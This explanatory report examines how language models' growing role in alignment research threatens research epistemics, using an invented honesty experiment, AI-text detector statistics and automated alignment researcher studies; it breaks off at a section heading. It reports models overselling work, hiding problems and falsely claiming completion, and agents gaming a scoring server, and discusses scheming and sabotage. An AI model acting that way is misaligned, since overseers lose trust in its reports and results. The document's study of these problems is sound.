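# Risks to Research Epistemics When Language Models Help Write Alignment Research

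## What research epistemics is and where language models enter alignment research

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and how to check whether they do. It is a young field that combines machine learning and philosophy, with researchers at AI companies, government institutes, universities and nonprofits. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do a growing share of the daily work. They write code, run experiments, summarise papers, draft prose and sometimes review it.

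Research epistemics means the practices by which a field comes to hold beliefs in proportion to the evidence. It has five steps: framing a question, testing it, reporting the result, having other people review the report, and combining the result with other results into an overall view. A field can go wrong at any step without anyone lying. The stakes are unusual in alignment research because its conclusions include whether a particular AI system is safe to release.

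### Why alignment research relies on proxies

People who try to make AI systems more capable can usually measure what they are trying to improve. They train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that alignment researchers have no such loop, because nobody can safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Researchers instead measure an alignment proxy, such as the score on an honesty benchmark or the behaviour of a "model organism", a model deliberately trained to have some fault so that researchers can study it.

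In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, calls automated auditing the best alignment metric to date but also "very imperfect". Roughly as Leike describes it, an auditing model receives a scenario to investigate, for instance that the target model is about to be shut down unless humans come to harm. The auditor tries to get the target to misbehave, and a separate judge model grades what happened. Two language models are therefore part of the measurement before anyone has asked one to help with the paper. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study in which AI agents looked for fixes to known faults, similarly cautions that its own benchmark and auditing scores are only proxies for how a model misbehaves once people are using it.

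Every alignment result therefore leaves a gap between the number measured and the property people care about, and someone has to judge how large that gap is.

### One experiment, step by step

Suppose a team of three wants to know whether a new training method makes a chatbot more honest. (The team, the method and all the numbers are invented.)

Honesty could mean, for example, not stating falsehoods, admitting ignorance, or not misleading people with carefully chosen truths. One of the three team members asks a language model for ten ways to turn the question into an experiment and picks the fourth, which is to put factual questions to the chatbot while a user insists on the wrong answer and count how often it gives in. The test is a good one, but the model chose the options, and another team asking the same model would probably have seen similar ones. Such requests are now common. Liao,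 Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists in seven fields and found that scientists exploring research directions often ask ChatGPT to propose what to investigate. Once they have a specific question in mind, they typically ask the model to refine or evaluate it.

A coding agent, meaning a language model that can write and run programs by itself, then prepares 400 questions and a grading script and uses them to test the chatbot before and after the new training. The chatbot asserts the false answer 120 times (30%) before the training and 48 times (12%) after it, which looks like a large improvement.

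However, the retrained chatbot declined to answer 240 of the 400 questions. Of the 160 answers it gave, 48 were false, which is 30% again. This is what we would expect if the chatbot had learned to decline three in five questions more or less at random and was otherwise as easy to pressure as before. The agent divided the 48 false answers by 400 instead of 160, which gives 12% and obscures this. The code has no bug, and a person might have done the same.

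A model then drafts the paper. It writes in the abstract that the method "cuts dishonesty by 60%", which is arithmetically correct, and includes a fluent paragraph on earlier work, with references. The authors read the draft through, change some wording and submit it.

The referee has five papers to review that week, so she asks a model to list this one's weaknesses. The model might give a sensible but generic list (one chatbot, few questions, no comparison with other methods). If it also flags the refusals, it has done better than a tired referee would have.

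A year later, someone at an AI company has to decide whether a new system trained with this method is safe to release. An assistant collects ten studies of the method, all favourable. If six of them used the pushy-user test and let the same agent choose the denominator, the ten provide an amount of evidence closer to that of five independent studies. Bowkis and colleagues call the resulting judgement an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate from all the available evidence of how likely a new model is to be safe. They think mistaking overlapping evidence for independent evidence is one way automated alignment research could end in disaster.

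### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Some research tasks are much easier to check than others. Bowkis and colleagues, building on a distinction made by Leike, place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as checking a mathematical proof, has clear success criteria that experts agree on. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what an experiment implies, has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it.

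A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. It is hard to specify what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people recognise buses reliably, so they can supervise a model that does the same. Hard-to-supervise tasks are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A plausible example is deciding how much evidence ten overlapping studies together provide about a new AI system. Using more reviewers helps when their errors are random, but if they all lean the same way, adding reviewers increases confidence in the judgement without making it more accurate.

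It may be hard for a research group to give models the crisp tasks and keep the fuzzy ones, because a task that looks crisp can contain fuzzy judgements. Most people would have called the coding job in the honesty experiment crisp, and dividing 48 by 400 was, but choosing 400 as the denominator was a judgement about what honesty is. Bowkis and colleagues make the same observation about automated red teaming, in which models probe another model for weaknesses. The agent has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to construct the environment and how to interpret what the target did.

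Leike writes that decisions based on taste currently take up only a very small fraction of the time spent on alignment research. That may well be right, but time seems like the wrong measure of how much such judgements matter, since the choice of denominator took no time. Leike also acknowledges that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, although it devoted a good part of that year's oversight research to them.

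*Can we safely automate alignment research* (Carlsmith, 2025) divides the field differently, by how people evaluate the work. Some research tries to improve a measurable score. Other research resembles normal empirical science, where people argue over how to interpret results but can run another experiment. Conceptual research, such as working out a threat model or an overall safety argument, can only be checked by thinking about it and arguing. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about handing empirical alignment research to AI systems, because people have a decent record of evaluating that kind of work in physics and biology, but he worries most about conceptual research.

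Most of the honesty experiment falls on his hopeful side, because another group can rerun it, count the refusals separately, and find the mistake. But nobody can run an experiment to settle whether giving in to a pushy user over trivia is related to how a far more capable system would behave when lying would benefit it, at least not before that system exists and people have come to depend on it.

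### Six phases of AI research work

"Model assistance" covers everything from fixing a comma to running a whole project, so a scale is useful. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, proposes one that divides the work of a frontier AI company into six phases and more than sixty tasks. O\*NET is a database that economists use to break jobs into tasks. In the table below, the descriptions in the second column follow the summary in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), and the other two columns map the phases onto the invented experiment and the five steps.

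| Phase | The work | In the honesty experiment | Step of research epistemics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Studying honesty at all | Framing |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Picking the pushy-user test | Framing |
| Build | Code and datasets | The 400 questions and the grading script | Testing |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware | Retraining the chatbot and questioning it | Testing |
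| Analyze | Experiments, models, outside work | Dividing by 400 or by 160; weighing the ten studies | Testing, reviewing, combining |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, decisions | The paper and the referee's comments | Reporting, reviewing |

Epoch AI rates the depth of AI assistance on each task from 0 to 5. At 0 AI adds nothing, and at 1 it is occasionally convenient for lookups or polishing a write-up. At 2 it speeds up parts of the task while a person drives and reviews everything. At 3 it does large chunks under close direction. At 4 it completes most of the task from a high-level request, and the person supervises, corrects course and approves the output. At 5 it works from end to end with little or no human involvement. The range from 2 to 4 probably matters most for research epistemics, because that is where people stop reviewing everything and start approving results. For example,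 someone on the honesty team who reads the grading script at level 2 may see only the reported figure of 12% at level 4.

Epoch AI describes the ratings as quite subjective and the list as a first attempt. The list is meant to track how fast AI companies are automating their research, not whether that research is correct, and it has no separate phase for peer review.

OpenAI has sorted the output of its own coding agents by these phases. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of that output in August 2026 and that people still set the research priorities, even though the company's agents now finish close to half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they receive. The planning figure may understate the agents' influence, because OpenAI counted tokens, the word fragments that models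 produce, and influence does not scale with tokens. For example, the fourth item on the honesty team's menu was perhaps twenty words long, but it determined everything that followed.

### Four risks, and two things they are not

A fabricated citation is a reference to a work that does not exist, or one whose identifying details are substantially invented. The draft on honesty might attribute a study of pushy users to two real researchers who never wrote it. Anyone who looks up the study will discover within minutes that the citation is fabricated, so the damage depends on how many people check.

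A subtle error is a mistake that survives ordinary reading and review because the work looks sound. The denominator is an example. Nobody can find this kind of error by looking it up. Somebody has to redo part of the analysis, or at least open the raw data and question the 240 refusals.

Homogenized framing can't be detected by reading any single paper. Suppose forty teams ask the same few models how to test honesty, and thirty of them end up testing whether a chatbot sticks to correct trivia answers when a user pushes back. Hardly anyone checks whether chatbots mislead people by leaving things out, and the field slowly comes to treat "honest" as meaning "stands its ground on trivia". This is related to correlated errors, which are mistakes that tend to occur together, but a framing can spread without any of the papers containing a mistake.

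A paper can also contain claims that nobody vouches for. Suppose a model adds the sentence "These results suggest that honesty generalises across domains" to a draft. None of the three authors had thought so, and none of them objected when they read it. The claim may be true, but readers treat a sentence in a paper as testimony, a statement that a person puts forward as their own belief and can be asked to defend. If a reader asks what the sentence means and the authors have to ask the model, the sentence was not testimony.

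All four differ from fraud, which requires a person who intends to deceive. A researcher who noticed the 30% and reported only the 12% would be committing fraud, but the invented team never noticed the 30%. Both could write the same paper, word for word, which is partly why it is so hard to tell carelessness from dishonesty by reading the paper.

They also differ from sabotage, where a model deliberately corrupts research to serve a goal of its own, but the boundary is not sharp. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), by Ryan Greenblatt, describes models that oversell their work, fail to mention problems and claim to have finished when they clearly have not, mostly on larger and harder tasks. Greenblatt calls this misalignment in a "mundane behavioral sense". Bowkis and colleagues reserve "scheming" for a model that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden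 objective. Overselling alone does not meet that definition, so it belongs with the subtle errors when the people checking the work miss it.

From here on, this report excludes deliberate sabotage. Bowkis and colleagues also exclude it, and Carlsmith postpones it, to see what can go wrong without it. Defending against a saboteur requires different methods, and ruling out sabotage would not be enough if researchers can convince themselves of false claims with the help of models that have no hidden agenda.

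### The human baseline

These faults all predate language models. People cite papers they have not read, choose denominators that make their results look better, follow fashions and put their names on work they barely contributed to. Whole fields can share such faults. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, despite a lack of supporting evidence. Physicists abandoned it only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physics recovered because its hypotheses are easy to test. Psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify with confidence, has corrected itself less well.

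So finding errors in model-assisted papers does not establish much, since research already had faults without models. The important question is whether model assistance adds to those faults or removes some of them, and it could plausibly do either.

Using language models for research may introduce unfamiliar kinds of mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names its evaluation file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to make this mistake, so a human reviewer is unlikely to look for it. Carlsmith points out that people assess a colleague's work partly by knowing the colleague, and in particular by having good evidence that she is trying to get it right and not just to please them. That evidence is harder to get for a model, so people have to rely more on the output itself.

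Language models also make results easier to check. Leike suggests having models replicate the most interesting findings many times, and the honesty team could have asked an agent to recompute its result under every reasonable treatment of the refusals, probably within a few hours. The usefulness of that check depends on whether the agent would divide by 400 again.

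## How much alignment text and code models now write

Nobody has measured what share of alignment research language models write, but there are related measurements of how many computer science papers read as if a model wrote them, how heavily models were used to write submissions to one interpretability workshop, and how much of the code at AI companies comes from agents. Outsiders have to estimate the amount of model-written text from its style, while companies can count lines of code and agent hours in their own records and choose which counts to publish.

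### Word frequencies across a whole literature

The older method for text uses word frequencies to estimate how much of a literature models wrote, without identifying who wrote any particular paper. Language models overuse certain words, so those words become more common when many authors start using models. Suppose that "intricate" appears in 1% of the sentences people write and in 11% of the sentences a model writes (both numbers are invented). If it appears in 3% of the sentences in this year's abstracts, and nothing else has changed, a model wrote about a fifth of all the sentences, because a mixture of 80% human and 20% model sentences would contain the word 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11% = 3% of the time.

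Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, applied this idea to many words at once. Their method treats the sentences in a batch of papers as draws from the mixture (1 − α)P + αQ, where P is the word frequencies in human sentences, Q is those in model sentences, and α is the share of sentences that models wrote. It picks the α that makes the observed words most probable. Liang and colleagues took P from papers written in 2020 and Q from text they generated with a language model. They tested the method on sets of sentences with known proportions of model text, from none to a quarter, built using papers from 2022 that predate ChatGPT. The estimates were off by less than 3.5 percentage points.

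By September 2024, an estimated 22.5% of sentences in computer science abstracts were written with help from language models, compared with 7.7% in mathematics. The computer science estimate for November 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, was 2.4%, which is about what the method's error alone would produce. In computer science, the share was higher in abstracts, introductions and related work sections than in methods and experiments sections, so people in 2024 seem to have used models more to present a study than to describe what they did.

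Those figures are now mostly of historical interest, because they are more than two years old and the method becomes less reliable over time. Newer models tend to use different words, and people pick up words from what they read, so the gap between P and Q changes. A share of sentences is also hard to interpret. The estimate would be 22.5% if every author let a model rewrite a sentence or two of each abstract, or if fewer than a quarter of authors handed the whole abstract to a model. The method can't distinguish these cases, and the second is much more worrying for research epistemics.

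### Detectors and their errors

Many of the figures below rely on Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. It is a neural network trained to tell model-written text from human writing, and like other such detectors, it works on one document at a time. A count of flagged papers has to be corrected for errors before it can serve as an estimate of prevalence, since a detector misses some model-written documents and flags some human ones.

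Let p be the true share of model-written documents. The true-positive rate is the fraction of those that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the fraction of human-written documents that it flags by mistake. Then

flagged share = p × true-positive rate + (1 − p) × false-positive rate,

and solving for p gives

p = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

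This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The word "intricate" served as a very poor detector, with a true-positive rate of 11% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and the formula gives (3 − 1) / (11 − 1) = 20%, the same answer as before.

Estimates of how much text models write depend heavily on the detectors' error rates. Pangram and another detector, GPTZero, both classified 1,466 quantum physics abstracts from April 2026. Pangram flagged 394 (27%) and GPTZero flagged 598 (41%).

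| | GPTZero: AI | GPTZero: human |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram: AI | 373 | 21 |
| Pangram: human | 225 | 847 |

If Pangram is always right, GPTZero catches 373 of the 394 model-written abstracts (95%) and wrongly flags 225 of the 1,072 human ones (21%), and the formula adjusts GPTZero's 41% to (41 − 21) / (95 − 21) = 27%. If GPTZero is always right instead, Pangram catches 373 of 598 model-written abstracts (62%) and wrongly flags 21 of 868 human ones (2.4%), and the formula adjusts Pangram's 27% to (27 − 2.4) / (62 − 2.4) = 41%. The table fits both assumptions equally well, so estimating the true share requires other evidence.

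Abstracts from before ChatGPT show how often a detector wrongly flags human writing, because hardly anyone was using a language model to write them. A detector that wrongly flags a fifth of human abstracts would flag about a fifth of those from 2021. This check can fail if the detector was trained on the old abstracts, labelled as human, because it might recognise them without being any good at recognising human writing in general. The flagged share would then jump for papers written after the training data ends. In quantum physics, the share Pangram flags instead rises gradually, mostly from the middle of 2024 onwards, which looks much more like people adopting a tool.

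The true-positive rate is harder to estimate, because nobody has a large set of recent papers whose real authorship is known. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, say that errors on recent papers are practically impossible for them to evaluate. We know fairly well that Pangram rarely flags human authors, but we know little about how much model-written text it misses. If it has no false positives and catches 80% of model-written abstracts, the true share in quantum physics is 34%, not 27%. It seems best to treat figures from a cautious detector as lower bounds.

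Another possible explanation is that some of the 225 abstracts that only GPTZero flagged are human drafts that a model polished. If so, the two detectors differ on those abstracts more in how they label model-edited text than in what they detect.

### Computer science papers since 2023

In October 2025, arXiv, the website where most computer scientists post papers before peer review, decided to stop accepting reviews, surveys and position papers that no journal or conference has accepted. It cited the amount of model-written text in such papers but published no numbers. Prompted by this decision, Elazar and Antoniak ran both methods on the titles and abstracts of computer science papers. They tested the methods on papers from 2020 to 2022, when almost nobody was using language models. Pangram produced no false positives. The word-frequency method, in a version that uses only adjectives, attributed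 1.9% of ordinary papers and 13.1% of reviews to language models, apparently because human-written reviews somewhat resemble ChatGPT's writing. Elazar and Antoniak therefore applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to the word-frequency estimates.

| Computer science papers | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews, word frequencies (corrected) | 12.9% | 28.2% |
| Reviews, Pangram | 7.4% | 43.3% |
| Other papers, word frequencies (corrected) | 6.2% | 18.9% |
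| Other papers, Pangram | 2.7% | 23.3% |

Both methods show a steep rise, but they swap places. In 2023 the word-frequency estimates are higher than Pangram's, and by 2025 they are lower. That is what we would expect if newer models had dropped some of the adjectives that gave the older ones away, although the two methods differ in other ways too. (Elazar and Antoniak count even Pangram's "possibly AI" label as model-written, for example.)

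arXiv has no alignment category, so alignment papers mostly appear under machine learning (where 9.9% of papers are model-written), artificial intelligence (13.0%), computation and language (8.8%), or computers and society (20.2%). These rates are pooled over several years, which makes them lower than the figures for 2025. Across ten categories, the rate is strongly correlated (0.89) with the proportion of reviews and position papers, and Elazar and Antoniak mention safety as a topic with many more of these than usual. Alignment researchers also write a lot of threat models, agendas and arguments, which look more like position papers than experiments. This gives some reason to expect a somewhat higher rate in alignment than the average for machine learning, but not a strong one, since a pattern across ten broad categories may not hold for a small field inside them.

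The newest figures are higher and less reliable. In July 2026 a developer posting on Hacker News as dopamine_daddy (2026) described running a home-made detector over the full text of 12,750 arXiv papers from 2021 to 2026. It flagged 39% of the papers from January 2026, and in computer science the flagged share peaked at 65%. Before ChatGPT it was 0.4%. NeuronFeed, a news site that summarised the scan, gives 30% to 40% for recent submissions, not for the whole sample.

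A false-positive rate of 0.4% makes almost no difference to a flagged share of 39%. The true-positive rate matters far more. The corrected share is 38.8% if the detector catches everything and 48.5% if it catches 80%. The developer tuned the detector to avoid false alarms, so it probably misses a fair amount. The flagged share in mathematics was 0.7%, and the developer suspects that the detector doesn't work on pages full of proofs.

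Readers raised serious complaints about the scan. One said that the write-up itself was AI-generated and that its section on calibration was close to uninterpretable. Another asked whether old papers had leaked into the training data, and the developer replied, "I tried my best to avoid leakage." A third pointed out that papers from before ChatGPT are an imperfect control because research fashions and vocabulary change anyway. The scan deserves less weight than the work of Elazar and Antoniak. Their results are compatible, though, because one covers abstracts averaged over 2025 and the other covers whole papers at a peak. Between a quarter and two thirds of new computer science papers in 2026 probably contain enough model-written prose to be detectable, and there is no obvious reason alignment papers would be an exception.

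### One interpretability workshop

No one seems to have audited alignment papers as a whole, or the posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where alignment researchers publish much of their less formal work. The closest thing to such an audit covers a workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. Many, but not all, of the people who do this research do it for the sake of alignment.

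The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. Its organisers split each paper into chunks and used Pangram, an AI-text detector, to calculate the percentage flagged as model-written. Model-written text became more common with each edition, but more than 90% of spotlight papers had under a quarter of their chunks flagged. Rejected papers contained the most flagged text. The organisers also turned away 59 submissions before review, but only when the abstract was incomprehensible or the references included egregious fabrications.

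People who let a model write the whole paper may also tend to put little work into the research, or referees may mark down papers that sound like a chatbot, regardless of their content. The organisers' experience supports the first explanation, at least for the worst cases. Although they are specialists in the subject, they often read an abstract three times without finding out what it claimed.

The share of workshop submissions with a single author also rose, from about 9% in 2024 to 24% in 2026, and these papers had more flagged text than average. This suggests that one person with an agent can now produce work that used to take a group. Solo authors, however, have no coauthor to question details of the code, such as why a script divides by 400.

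The workshop had referees, but much alignment research reaches readers as preprints or forum posts that no referee has reviewed, so model-written text that a referee would reject can still be read. On SciRate, a site where quantum physicists vote on new preprints, abstracts that detectors flag as model-written get about as many votes as the others. Either the flagged papers are as good as the rest, or the voters can't tell that they're worse.

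### What a score of zero leaves out

LessWrong also screens posts with Pangram, and its moderators announced a stricter LLM policy in 2026. In the comments on the announcement, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said that he often dictates a rough draft and gives the recording to Gemini, along with samples of his earlier writing and instructions to preserve his voice. He then edits the result until he is happy with it. He linked to four widely read posts, including "A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability", and said that Gemini had helped substantially with them. A moderator looked up their Pangram scores, and all four were 0.0.

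Whether the detector missed something depends on what it was supposed to find. Nanda says that most of the phrasing is his own and that he cuts anything the model adds that he would consider false testimony. Another moderator regarded cleaning up a dictated draft as completely different from the uses the policy was aimed at. Zero looks about right as a measure of whether a person stands behind the claims, but it is wrong for all four posts if the aim is to count influential alignment posts that passed through a language model. At least two other commenters said they write in a similar way, and one of them was two thirds of the way through a long series of posts.

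Less careful authors can get a low score too. In the Hacker News discussion of the arXiv scan, one commenter reported that after they ran Claude Opus 4.8 text through the writing assistant Grammarly, Pangram rated it entirely human on every attempt. Another tested a mostly AI-generated text of their own with the new detector and got 5%. These are anecdotes, but anyone can repeat the test in a few minutes, and authors who want to hide their AI use presumably do.

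A larger gap than evasion is that a detector estimates only who worded a passage, and wording is a small part of research. The analyst who compared Pangram with GPTZero on the quantum-physics abstracts wrote every word of the resulting article by hand, but used language models and agents to help gather and analyse the data. In the hypothetical honesty experiment, the agent would have chosen the denominator even if the three authors had typed the whole paper themselves.

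### Code at Anthropic

A company's own systems record much of the code its agents write, so researchers don't have to guess the amount from style. The most detailed figures are in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code.

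In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and by that autumn news articles were reporting that this had come true at Anthropic. Redwood Research disputed this at the time in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* The estimates depend partly on which code is counted. According to Anthropic, its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code, whereas the 80% figure covers only lines merged into production. The 80% figure is also conservative, since the company can't trace every line that Claude wrote, and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools rather than people.

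The scripts matter more for research epistemics. A grading script like the one in the honesty experiment typically runs for a few days and never becomes part of a product. At Anthropic, a version of Claude now automatically reviews every proposed change before it enters the main codebase. The company estimates that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. A script that nobody merges would presumably skip it. Models may therefore write a larger share of the code behind research results than of other code, and that code may also get the least checking.

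Anthropic assesses Claude's code by whether it works and whether other engineers can understand it and build on it. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, counting one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. The evidence on the second criterion is staff opinion. Many employees thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is about equal now, though not everyone agrees. The honesty team's script would have met both criteria, because it ran without errors, anybody could read it, and the user didn't notice anything to correct.

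In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower, partly because the research group METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up. Anthropic found that its typical engineer merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

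The eightfold figure is useful here even if productivity has risen much less, because people are supposed to review all those lines of code. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

### Agents at OpenAI

OpenAI measures its agents' work by running time. By mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, whereas before June they had worked less in total than the people. At that ratio, a team of three would have more than nine agent-workdays of output to review each day. Use varied widely between researchers. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at list prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. In November, Udinmwen reported that the heaviest users had reached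 $23,000.

OpenAI has also tried to measure how often its agents succeed, since running time measures only effort. Its November 2026 follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, focuses on how uneven the agents' abilities are. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates. In October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of jobs that involved writing the code that serves a finished model to users.

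A low success rate isn't necessarily bad for research epistemics. If an agent's code crashes, the researcher finds out at once and nothing false enters the literature. The dangerous tasks are those where the agent seems to have succeeded, and these figures may not capture them well. In OpenAI's September analysis, an automated classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the company left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. This makes sense for tracking engineering progress, but it also removes many of the fuzzy tasks, because nobody can look up their outcomes.

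People still steered the agents a good deal. In the six months before the September analysis, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. Anthropic has some evidence that this division of labour still makes sense. It took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, given the outcome of the session, rated the model's suggestion better than the researcher's next move in 64% of cases. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, it rated the model's suggestion better only about 20% of the time.

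Agents also replace conversations between researchers. OpenAI says that several teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments weren't working, but attendance has dropped so far that one team stopped holding them. It also reports fewer posts to a main internal help channel. An employee at Anthropic describes the same change as the end of an economy of small favours, in which each request for help created "a little debt, a little mutual awareness." In these conversations, a colleague looks at your experiment and asks why you set it up that way, which is a useful check even though nobody counts it as review. Agents are faster and, by most accounts, better at fixing the immediate problem, but this informal checking has no obvious replacement.

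### Alignment teams, academics and independent groups

None of these company figures is specific to alignment research, and neither company has published a separate figure for its alignment team. The 80% covers all the code that Anthropic merges, including code for its products. The poll of 130 people covers research teams of every kind. OpenAI uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Anthropic does describe one alignment project that agents ran almost from start to finish, but a demonstration doesn't show how the team usually works.

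The alignment teams probably use agents heavily, since they have the same tools as their colleagues and, like them, spend much of their time writing scripts, starting training runs and reading logs. It is harder to guess whether they use agents more or less than their colleagues do. Alignment experiments are often small and self-contained, which suits agents well. But more of the work consists of judgements that nobody can check against a known answer, and a careful researcher might make those without an agent.

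For academics, the best evidence comes from ChatGPT conversations. In a study of 1,819 scientists, Liao and colleagues found that reading and writing account for more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages, and that 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. All of them had signed up for a plan for academic researchers, and computer science was only one of seven fields, so the numbers describe scientists who chose to use ChatGPT, not alignment researchers specifically. The numbers also leave out anything the same people did with other companies' coding agents.

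The most relevant result for research epistemics is that, on average, the scientists followed up on about one in three requests by asking ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its answer. They did so more often when a request called for more scientific expertise. They may have checked some of the other answers by opening the data or asking a colleague, but those checks wouldn't appear in the chat logs.

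There is hardly any systematic evidence on how much independent alignment organisations and individual researchers use models. The workshop submissions and LessWrong comments suggest that model assistance is common among them and ranges from tidying a dictated draft to writing most of a paper. Small groups have fewer engineers than the companies, so a coding agent probably makes a bigger difference to what they can attempt, but they also have fewer people to review what it produces.

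## What happened when models carried out alignment research themselves

In most of the work described so far, people decided what to try and models did part of the job. In two experiments published in 2026, researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme let models make those decisions too. They gave teams of Claude agents an alignment problem and a score to raise, and the agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and chose what to do next. Agents that work this way are called automated alignment researchers (AARs). In both experiments, the agents outscored human researchers by a wide margin. The improvements look real, but the comparisons with people are less informative than they seem, and most of the evidence comes from small models.

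### Learning from a weak teacher

If AI systems become better than people at some task, people may have to train them using judgements that are often wrong. Researchers study a small version of this problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model, standing in for people, supervises a stronger one. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents research this problem in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The weak model had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and the strong model had four billion.

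The main task was to look at two chatbot replies and predict which one people preferred. The teacher labels a set of training examples and gets many of them wrong. The student has to learn from these labels without copying the mistakes, which is possible because it already knows more about language than the teacher does. The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy),

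where the ceiling is the accuracy the same student reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80% (both numbers are invented). A student that reaches 65% has a PGR of 0.25, and one that reaches 79% has a PGR of 0.95. At 0 the student is no better than its teacher, and at 1 the wrong labels have cost it nothing.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and got a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days. Each had its own isolated computer, and they shared a forum for findings and a store of code. They never saw the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a server that returned a PGR. They reached 0.97 after about 800 agent-hours. The effort cost roughly $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

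Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these suggestions made much less progress, although they still got almost three times the human score. Agents did worse when given more detailed guidance, in the form of a fixed workflow, than when they could run a small test of an idea before committing to it.

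People could still understand the agents' ideas. One method, with a PGR of 0.75, uses the student's internal representations of the training examples to keep the half whose teacher labels best fit the labels of similar examples. This is not hard to follow, although Wen and colleagues call the idea "alien". They report that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took them far less time than devising those solutions would have.

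The agents' 0.97 against the two people's 0.23 shows that $18,000 worth of agents got much further than two people did in a week. That is impressive, but it doesn't establish that Claude has better ideas than alignment researchers. The two people were tuning other people's methods rather than inventing their own, and they put in about 14 person-days, while the agents put in 800 hours, or 100 eight-hour days.

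The 0.97 is probably also somewhat too high. The agents could submit as often as they liked and keep whatever happened to score well. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned their test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. Some agents also gamed the scoring in ways that none of the researchers had predicted, though Anthropic says it detected and disqualified those entries.

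### From chat to mathematics, code and Claude

As a stronger test, the researchers applied two of the agents' best ideas from the chat task to two new tasks, checking mathematical answers and checking code, using the same teacher and student. They could adjust settings such as the learning rate, but not the methods themselves. The top method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which is still about double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code, apparently because it relies on the student's untrained guesses, which are much poorer for code.

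The researchers also tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes the idea as the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report by Wen and colleagues, it had scored 0.78 on the chat task, while others had scored 0.93 and 0.97. Nobody has reported trying the best method on a production model, so this trial doesn't show that it fails on one.

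The method failed because it relies on how strongly the untrained model prefers one reply to the other, and on production data this signal was too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured it badly, since they asked only for a one-letter answer and didn't let the model reason first. They may be right, but they also conclude more generally that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models used to develop them, and the results on code are consistent with this.

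### Ten faults and 1,601 methods

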